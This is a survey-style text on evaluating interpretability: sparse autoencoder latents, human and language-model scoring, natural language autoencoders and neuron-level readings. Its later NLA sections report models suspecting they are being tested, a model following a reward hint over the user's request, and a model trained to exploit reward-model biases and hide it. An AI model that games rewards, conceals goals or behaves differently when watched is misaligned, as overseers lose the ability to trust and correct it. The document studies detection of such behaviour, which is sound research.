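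A learner can still serve as a standard if the researcher also specifies the learner's starting level and how much teaching they get. For example, four world champions chose AlphaZero's move in 25 per cent of puzzles before seeing 12 to 16 worked examples, and in 47 per cent afterwards. That result is definite, but it is weak evidence about club players. Schut and colleagues picked world champions because AlphaZero's ideas were most likely to be in their zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A concept in that zone for a champion may be far outside it for almost everybody else.

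### Scoring latents against human annotations

Experiments with people are slow, and a large dictionary has too many latents to test them all this way. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use existing labels in place of a human reader. They define interpretability as how well a sparse autoencoder's latents match concepts that people have annotated in images. One of their datasets contains photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill colour or belly pattern. The other contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

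They first look for the latents that best match each attribute. A latent is "on" for an image if its activation is above zero, and it matches an attribute well if it is on for most images with the attribute and few without it. One attribute may be split across several latents, so the procedure can combine up to three and treat the attribute as present if any of them is on. Combinations consistently matched the annotations better than single latents.

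A match could be a coincidence of the data, for instance if birds with striped bellies usually sit on branches and the latent responds to branches. So Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that were meant to differ in exactly one attribute. They used an image-editing model to change a bird's belly from solid to striped, say, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. In the everyday scenes, they removed one type of object. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score for the birds is

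$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the latents matched to the new attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change in those matched to the old one. If the "striped" latents switch on in 60 per cent of pairs and the "solid" latents switch off in 50 per cent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. A latent that responded to branches would contribute nothing. This is close to a knob test, with an image editor turning the knob.

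The two measures often disagreed. With one common type of sparse autoencoder trained on the birds, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better up to about 2,000 latents, but their scores on the edited pairs peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the everyday scenes, most types had a similar problem at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The edits aren't perfect, though. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter and rejected about one in ten.

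The concepts in this evaluation are those of the people who drew up the attribute lists and labelled the images. Klotz and colleagues treat them as a practical measure of what human observers find meaningful, which is fair for a reader who shares that vocabulary. But a bird expert may draw distinctions that aren't among the 312 attributes, and a casual park visitor may not know what a bird's "crown" is. Marconato and colleagues had already complained that concept labels usually come from general collections and not from the person who will read the explanation, and that this person may attach a different meaning to the same word.

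A high score is therefore good evidence that a latent is readable to people who use the list. A low score is harder to interpret, because Klotz and colleagues' method can't match a latent to a concept that nobody annotated. The latent may be meaningless, or it may track something in the background or a real pattern that no one has named. The concepts that the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero could have scored close to zero on a list of standard chess terms.

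## What tests with human and machine readers measure

Researchers can test a latent without annotations by giving readers a task, such as choosing which of two new images activates it, and checking their answers against the model's activations. Early experiments used people as readers, but most now use language models, which are far cheaper. With either kind of reader, the score depends heavily on which wrong answers the reader has to reject.

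### Three tasks for people

One of the first tests of this kind concerned topic models, statistical programs that sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into "topics". A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and there is no reference answer for what it means. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took the five most probable words in a topic, added an intruder that was improbable there but probable in another topic, and shuffled the six. For each set, eight people recruited online picked the word that didn't belong. "Invoice" is easy to spot among violin, cello, flute, drum and harp. If people recognise no theme in a topic, they have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six. The study compared three types of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, and the models that were better at predicting unseen documents often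 had topics that people found less coherent.

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested whether people could learn a grouping from examples. They took clusters of photographs from two networks, SeLa and MoCo, that had trained on images without labels. An annotator saw some photographs from one cluster and then two new ones, and chose which of the two belonged. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In the easier version the wrong photograph was a random one from outside the cluster, and in the harder version it came from the most similar other cluster. The researchers grouped the results by purity, which is how closely a cluster matches a single category in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection:

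| Network | Purity of cluster | Correct, random alternative | Correct, similar alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 30–40% | 71.8% | 55.3% |
| SeLa | 90–100% | 98.8% | 72.2% |
| MoCo | 30–40% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| MoCo | 40–50% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| MoCo | 90–100% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

People did very well on many clusters that matched no ImageNet category, so they had learned groupings that a comparison with existing labels would not have revealed. But their scores fell by 15 to 35 points when the alternatives were similar. Someone who scores 99 per cent against random photographs may have learned only that the cluster has to do with vehicles. The boundary between two neighbouring clusters may also be arbitrary, in which case people could not have learned a further distinction.

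In a second task, Laina and colleagues replaced the example photographs with a short written description and asked for the same choice. A low score on this task can mean that the cluster is incoherent or that the description is bad. Comparing it with the score from the task with example photographs helps to distinguish the two.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a similar choice task on single units. Participants saw the images that activated a unit most and those that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), from 2014, and some were harder. This comparison between models fits the more recent result in *Capability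 ≠ Interpretability*. Participants scored lower when the new images activated the unit less extremely.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. The neuron that is active for both cat faces and car fronts may fail an intruder test, because people shown two cats, three cars and a teapot have little reason to pick the teapot. But it can pass a choice test that uses the same cats and cars as examples, because anyone who has noticed "cats or cars" will choose a new cat over a landscape. The reverse can happen with a latent that is active for farm animals only in children's stories. Its top words are duck, pig, cow, hen and goat, so people will spot an intruder at once, but they would be guessing if asked to choose between a children's story about ducks and a poultry farmer's report. A painter may also learn a texture from examples without being able to describe it, as the grandmasters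 learned moves from AlphaZero that had no name.

Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 170 responses per unit. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 latents, which is small by current standards, would need 2.8 million responses. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Its scores correlated well with the human ones, and it could cover more than 70 million units, but it has the same omissions as the choice test. For text, a language model usually replaces the human participants.

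### The automated interpretation score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. It works for a neuron or a latent in the same way:

1. Researchers run the model under study on a large amount of text and record when the feature is active.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads the excerpts with the strongest activations and writes a short description.
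3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the description and some new excerpts. It doesn't see the feature's activations, and predicts one for every token.
4. A program compares the predictions $\hat a$ with the actual activations $a$. The score is their correlation,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\hat a, a)}{\sigma_{\hat a}\, \sigma_a},$$

which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

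In many later versions, called detection, the second model predicts only whether the feature is active somewhere in an excerpt, and the score counts its correct predictions.

Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on texts about greyhounds and 0 on everything else. One explainer writes "greyhounds" and another writes "dogs". The simulator follows each description literally, predicting 10 or 0 for each of twenty texts:

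| Test texts | "Greyhounds" | "Dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on greyhounds, 10 random | 100% correct, ρ = 1 | 100% correct, ρ = 1 |
| 10 on greyhounds, 5 on other dogs, 5 random | 100% correct, ρ = 1 | 75% correct, ρ = 0.58 |
| 10 on greyhounds, 10 on other dogs | 100% correct, ρ = 1 | 50% correct, ρ undefined |

The last correlation is undefined because the prediction is always 10. A random sample of ten texts will almost never distinguish the two descriptions. If one text in a thousand is about a dog breed other than greyhounds, the sample has about a 1 per cent chance of containing such a text. Yet the difference matters to anyone who uses the label. If one text in ten thousand is about greyhounds, then ten out of every eleven texts that fit the description "dogs" don't activate the latent at all.

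The choice of positive examples also affects the score. Suppose a latent is strongly active for greyhounds and weakly active for whippets. If all the positive examples come from its strongest activations, the explanation "greyhounds" gets a perfect score even though it is too narrow.

A low score is also ambiguous because the fault may lie with either the description or the latent. A latent that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve" is coherent, but an explainer that attends to subject matter may call it "informal emails" and score badly. Conversely, a flawed latent can score well. If two latents divide the vocabulary of mathematics between them at random, each gets the description "mathematical terms" and passes a test against random text. Only a comparison of the two shows that neither covers the concept. Kim and colleagues set out to address the ambiguity with DECODE,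 which sorts latents into five categories, one for well-explained latents and four for different failures. A classifier extends an expert's judgements on a small sample to the rest. Kim and colleagues built DECODE because language models usually both write the descriptions and grade them, and they cite evidence that models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels that look interpretable.

Even a high score depends on which simulator is used. Given the description "citations of Title 26 of the United States Code", a language model will recognise tax law in many texts where most people won't. The score then shows that the description is usable by a reader with enough background knowledge to apply it as the simulator does. A high score also doesn't show that the feature is important to how the model works, since features from networks with random weights can score well too.

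### Natural language autoencoders

The automated score applies to one feature at a time, so someone must first divide the activations into features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that skips this step and turns a whole activation vector into a few paragraphs of English. The paper comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

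A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, both derived from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $h$ in place of one word of its prompt and writes a text $z$. The reconstructor sees only the text and produces a vector $R(z)$. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction,

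$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several texts for the same vector, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those the reconstructor decoded best.

The ball-sorter shows what the loss measures. Let the verbaliser write "small red ball" for (0.9, 0.2) and "large blue ball" for (0.1, 0.8), and let the reconstructor turn these texts into (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7). The squared error is 0.02 for each ball. Someone who ignored the text and always answered with the average, (0.5, 0.5), would have an error of 0.25. The fraction of variance explained is therefore

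$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.02}{0.25} = 0.92.$$

Two copies of a language model can't do this without further training, because neither has processed an activation vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise several passages of text. They then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. This warm-up gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

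Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they already knew something that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. On three Claude models, the NLAs' texts became more informative during training, though some gains were small. In one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers point out that a language model that simply read the input would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing one NLA with another.

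They also state plainly that the training objective rewards neither readability nor faithfulness. The text only has to contain what the reconstructor needs.

### Does decodable text mean the same to a person?

Suppose the ball-sorter's verbaliser writes "large blue ball" for every small red ball, and "small red ball" for every large blue one. The reconstructor learns to undo the swap, so the error is still 0.02 and the FVE still 0.92, but a person who reads either description will get the ball's size and colour wrong.

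Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by shuffling the texts' paragraphs, paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French before decoding. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the information isn't concealed in odd spellings or word order. But the tests don't rule out a consistent swap, because a reconstructor that maps "large blue ball" to the small red one will do the same with "big blue sphere" or *grosse balle bleue*.

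The main safeguard against such codes is the warm-up, which ties the text to ordinary English from the start. In early runs without it, some texts degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went on rising. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shows how much the starting point matters. One NLA began from ordinary summaries and another from summaries written to be false. After training, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent. When a language model checked their claims about the input, they scored 7.6 and 0.7 per cent for truth, respectively. These figures come from a small model and a short training run, and the Claude NLAs do much better, but they show that reconstruction can be good even when the text misinforms its reader.

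The Claude NLAs also produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names and details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the texts for themes.

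All of this concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check directly. The interesting claims are about plans or suspicions attributed to the model, and the best evidence about them comes from editing the text. In the swapped ball-sorter, changing the text to "small red ball" and decoding it produces the vector for a large blue ball, so the ball goes into the wrong bin. Editing can therefore reveal a mistranslation that paraphrasing would miss.

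Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's text mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted related words to match, decoded the old and new texts, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house". In another test, a system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text made the model give odd numbers much more often. This result is more convincing than the first because the edited text didn't name the answer that the model switched to. In both cases the words affected the model's output roughly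 as a person would expect from their meaning, but the success rate of about half with the couplet suggests that the match may be quite loose.

### Reading what a model doesn't say

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release, partly to find out whether the model suspected it was being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's readings changed when the suspicion should have changed.

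The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the text for any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. A language model graded the texts, and its grades matched those of two authors on 97 per cent of 186 texts. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's responses never expressed suspicion. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged, and pushing the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved the readings in the expected direction.

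This is fairly good evidence that the readings track something like suspicion. The percentages themselves mean little, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, because the any-of-50 rule is arbitrary. If the NLA falsely mentioned an evaluation at one token in a hundred, the rule would flag about 40 per cent of transcripts. The low figure for coding sessions suggests that the real false-alarm rate is much lower. The rule can also miss suspicion. On one test, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it.

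NLAs also helped to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it answered. This led the auditors to search the training data, where they found examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply.

The most demanding test was a complete audit of a model with a planted fault. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the biases. According to Noqta, a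 technology site, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, against less than 3 per cent for the alternatives.

Agents with NLAs could succeed without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They found a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models either, so the result depends on which layer the NLA is trained on.

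This success is harder to interpret because the verbaliser began as a copy of the faulty model, so its own weights already held what that model had learned from the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training bringing out this latent knowledge. An auditor can use the knowledge whatever its source, but if some of it came from the verbaliser's own weights, the text is not simply a translation of the activation the verbaliser received.

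### How many neurons can people read?

The tests described so far concern latents, clusters and whole vectors. In 2026 researchers returned to single neurons, which had scored very poorly in early tests. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, the OpenAI project that introduced the automated score found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

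Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. It estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90 per cent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in many recent models can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others.

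The model, the tools and the threshold all changed between the figure of under 2 per cent and the figure of 90 per cent, so the rise may not reflect a discovery about neural networks.

The clearest evidence that changing the model improves interpretability comes from vision. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still gives messy late layers. This suggests that the new design made the difference, because better tools alone would have helped with both versions. The result seems to conflict with the finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that people interpret newer vision models no better than InceptionV1,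 though they tested different models. An obvious next step would be to run their choice test on the retrained networks.

How people interpret a neuron depends on their tools, and early tools mostly examined the text before the neuron became active. One language model neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, and seems to have several unrelated functions as well, was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a similar neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is in the neuron's output, which makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. The automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts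 at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The John neuron has two jobs if counted by its inputs and one if counted by its output. Cammarata accepts that the 90 per cent figure depends on choices like this, and discusses several of them in a long note. One is how many of the weaker activations to include. Suppose the *Titanic* neuron is active on a hundred texts, of which the strongest twenty are about the ship, the next fifty about other voyages and the last thirty about steam engines. A rater who stops after twenty finds one job, while a rater who reads them all finds three related ones. The figure also depends on whether poles or whole neurons are counted. If every neuron had one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, 100 per cent of poles would be clean but no neuron would be.

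The most contentious choice is how to count meanings that share a history. Cammarata watched neurons develop during training and describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who has seen this happen can give a sensible explanation of why the three belong together, while someone who sees only the finished neuron may count two or three separate meanings. Similarly, the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes Cammarata's new explanation of the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, which is that both contain a V shape. If that is right, other V shapes should also activate the neuron, and anyone with the network can test this. Readers would still have to decide whether "V shape" counts as one concept. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters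 little compared with the reason things share a neuron.

### Scores and objections

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), depends less on such judgements. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had AI agents write a description of each neuron examined. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time.

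That figure comes from comparisons with random text, so it can't by itself show whether "greyhounds" or "dogs" is the better label. Two of their other tests are harder. In one, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Substituting these for the real ones repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. In the other, a model wrote new text to fit the description, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. A label that is too narrow could still do well on this second test, but one that is too broad should do badly, since an essay about poodles won't activate a greyhound neuron.

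Tigges and colleagues also found that the model barely uses weak activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations for each token in the parts of the network they studied, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE latents. It also partly justifies judging a neuron mainly by its strong activations, which would otherwise look like a choice made to get a high score.

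inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Suppose every one of those had a perfect one-line description. A person who read one description a second would need more than three days to get through a single token. So even if each neuron is legible, it doesn't follow that a person can read what the network did. The same group is preparing a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim itself.

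The choice of texts may also make neurons look easier to interpret than they are. Labels can shift with the dataset, as happened with BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on harder material, including gibberish, attempts to break a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. The post proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. That would be hard for a description of a *Titanic* neuron. Few of the scores in this literature include the comparison with reading the prompt.

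Other researchers doubt that the result changes much. In the replies collected in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, because a neuron can have a good label even if no one understands the computation it belongs to. Cammarata agrees that the result is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

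## Interpretable for what purpose

Someone who needs to stop a model from misbehaving may get no help from an accurate label for a neuron, but may succeed by using a direction that nobody has studied closely. So whether a representation is interpretable enough depends on the reader's purpose as well as on who the reader is. Once somebody names the purpose, researchers can usually measure something definite, although what they measure may not be interpretability.

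### Lipton's five aims

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked why researchers wanted interpretable models. They wanted several different things, often without specifying which: trust, insight into causes, models that keep working in new conditions, useful information for decision-makers, and fair decisions. Accuracy on test data captures none of these fully, so people ask for interpretability as well.

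Lipton was writing about whole models, and the bank's loan model shows how far apart the aims are. Each leads to a different question with its own test:

| Aim | The bank's question | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Does the model make mistakes that staff would avoid? | Compare its errors with those of staff on the same past loans |
| Causality | Would paying off a card make a borrower more likely to repay the loan? | Help a random half of a group of borrowers to pay off their cards, then compare repayment |
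| Transferability | Will the model still work in a recession? | Score applications from the last recession |
| Informativeness | Do explanations help loan officers to decide? | Compare officers' decisions with and without them |
| Fairness | Does the model treat ethnic groups differently? | Among borrowers who repaid, compare the groups' scores |

Only the informativeness test requires anyone to understand an explanation. Lipton makes the related point that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

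A feature can also serve one purpose and work against another. Lipton cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and gave those with asthma a lower risk. The records showed this pattern because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. The feature is therefore useful for forecasting deaths under current practice, but a doctor deciding whom to treat first should not rely on it, since giving patients with asthma less care would remove the reason for their low risk.

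"Has asthma" is equally easy to understand in both cases, so we can't use ease of understanding to decide whether the feature belongs in the model. But it helps people notice the problem, which would be much harder to spot if the same information were spread over fifty unnamed units. This matters because ordinary testing can miss such faults. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical classifier trained on photographs in which only basketballs are orange. It could do very well on more photographs from the same collection and still label a pumpkin as a basketball.

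### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), sorted tests of interpretability by how closely they resemble real use. The most direct kind gives real users a real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the help of an explanation while researchers count their mistakes. A cheaper kind gives people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. The cheapest kind uses no people, and a computer scores a stand-in for interpretability, such as sparsity.

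Most of the evidence about neurons and sparse autoencoders comes from simplified tasks, such as the choice tests with photographs, or from proxies, such as the automated interpretation score. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. Such experiments give some support to locality in vision models and much less to sparsity.

Testing an explanation on a real task gives a definite result only if the comparison is stated. Suppose loan officers review 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. They judge 70 correctly from the application alone, 78 when they also see the model's score, and 79 when they see both the score and an explanation. The score added eight correct decisions and the explanation added one more. How many the explanation added is a question with a right answer, unlike whether the explanation is interpretable,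 though a different group of officers might produce a different number. The number measures usefulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg argued is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Language identity: noise for search, a control for writing

Multilingual models give a good example of two purposes that pull in opposite directions. Suppose a search engine represents every text by two numbers. The first is 1 for English and −1 for French. The second runs from −1 to 1 according to how much the text is about gardening. An English query about roses has the vector (1, 0.8), and the engine returns whichever article is closest to it:

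| Article | Vector | Distance from query | Distance without the language number |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, about roses | (−1, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0 |
| English, about car repair | (1, −0.5) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

When the engine uses both numbers, it returns the article about car repair. If an engineer deletes the language number, it returns the one about roses. For someone who reads both languages and wants the most relevant article, the language number is noise.

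Suppose the same two numbers are inside a model that writes replies, in English when the first number is positive and in French when it is negative. Changing the first number from 1 to −1 produces a French reply about roses. The engineer needs this number to control the language of the reply, and would lose that control by deleting it.

Researchers have pursued both goals with real models. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast LangSAE, which removes language-related components from a multilingual model's text embeddings to improve search, with CLaS-Bench, which tests how well researchers can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reply in a chosen language. The same type of information is a nuisance in the first project and the target in the second. However, the two projects used different models, so nobody has shown that a single latent helps with one task and hurts the other.

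A linguist might have a third purpose, to learn whether a model handles past tense the same way in English and Russian. To support the claim that it does, a researcher would need to find corresponding features that track tense in both languages and show that editing them has corresponding effects. Finding latents that are active mainly on Russian text isn't enough, because they may respond only to Cyrillic letters. A researcher can check for this by writing the same sentences in Latin letters.

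In the two-number example, everyone can name the language number and predict its value. It is as interpretable as a unit can be, whether an engineer wants to delete it or turn it up. A score for search or language control therefore measures how well an operation serves a goal. The score can go from bad to good without anyone understanding the unit any better.

### Features against simpler methods

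We can still use usefulness to judge whether an elaborate tool is worth the effort. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had disappointing results on tasks with a known target.

One such task is classification. In sparse probing, researchers train a probe on a few SAE latents instead of on the activations. The latents can't contain information that the activations lack, because the SAE computes them from the activations. Researchers hope the latents put that information in a more usable form, so that a classifier needs fewer examples or works better on new kinds of text.

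Some studies of Google's Gemma models did find that SAE classifiers outperformed classifiers trained on the activation vector at a text's last token. That vector is a weak baseline in some cases. If the phrase that marks an email as fraudulent comes near the beginning, the vector at the end may retain little information about it, but a classifier that pools latents over the whole email can detect it. Any method that uses every token would have this advantage. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) added ordinary probes that pool activations from all tokens using learned attention weights, and the apparent advantage of pooled SAE probes shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole disagreement between studies to pooling, because the studies with positive results had also examined pooling. Finding the cause would require matching the models, data,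 choice of features and classifiers.

The gap is larger for steering. The simplest method averages a model's activations over text in the target language, subtracts the average over other text, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes. CLaS-Bench combines whether the reply is in the right language and whether it is relevant into one score. This difference-in-means method scored 84.5, while the version that used SAE latents scored 42.3.

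Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against concluding that SAE latents are half as good. The setting selected for the plain method edited layer 20, while the one selected for the SAE edited layer 25, and the two methods had different sets of layers to choose from. Both used a strength of 5, but the same multiplier may produce edits of different sizes if the two directions have different lengths. The result does show that the plain procedure worked much better than the SAE procedure as each was set up, which is most of what someone who just wants replies in French needs to know. Someone who wants to know whether latents are the wrong unit would have to repeat the comparison at the same layer, with edits of the same size.

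Reconstruction error is another complication in any comparison of this sort. Let $h$ be the original activation vector, $z$ the latents' strengths before an edit and $z'$ their strengths after it, and let $D$ and $b$ be the SAE's directions and constant. A researcher can replace $h$ with the edited reconstruction $b + Dz'$, which also discards whatever the SAE failed to capture. Or they can change only what the edit changes:

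$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the small red ball's vector, (0.9, 0.2), as (0.8, 0.3), and a researcher lowers the colour latent by 0.5. The edited reconstruction is (0.3, 0.3), which scores 0.3 and sends the ball to the right-hand bin. The second method gives (0.4, 0.2), which scores 0.6, so the ball stays on the left. The colour edit was the same both times, but the ball changed bins only when the edited vector also included the SAE's reconstruction error.

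Single neurons make a useful comparison because they need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and their effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Whether this counts as a success depends on how many labelled examples the user has. A company with ten thousand should probably train a classifier, but a researcher with none might find the neurons useful.

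### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Probes and difference-in-means directions both require a researcher to already have the concept and some examples of it. Suppose the ball-sorting network also responds to scratches. Nobody has labelled the photographs for scratches, so nobody will train a probe for them. A researcher who looks through an SAE's latents may find one where the photographs that activate it most strongly all show scratched balls. They can then label some photographs, train a probe and see what happens when they edit the activations.

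Here the case for SAEs is stronger. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls them a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery. SAEs have helped researchers find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models plan ahead without writing the plan down. They have also helped uncover a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. If researchers already know what they are looking for, though, the team thinks they do better to build a dataset for it.

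Discovery can tolerate more errors than monitoring can. The scratch latent can miss half the scratched balls and still give the researcher the right idea, but a monitor that missed half of all dangerous requests would be a serious problem. Even the instability of SAEs does less harm in discovery, because a second training run may find something that the first missed.

Other tools can do this job too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to generate leads in audits, and Shone and Dunlap found that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a developer could not have known from the models' lower test scores alone.

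Discovery is harder to score than classification because nobody can list in advance what there is to find. An experiment can confirm a lead, but we learn little from a paper that reports three confirmed discoveries unless we also know how many leads failed. We also want to know whether someone reading the model's ordinary outputs would have found the same things just as quickly.

### Two laboratories change direction

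Considerations like these led two of the largest interpretability teams to change what they work on. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). It would judge its progress by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals involving future ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" in a different sense.

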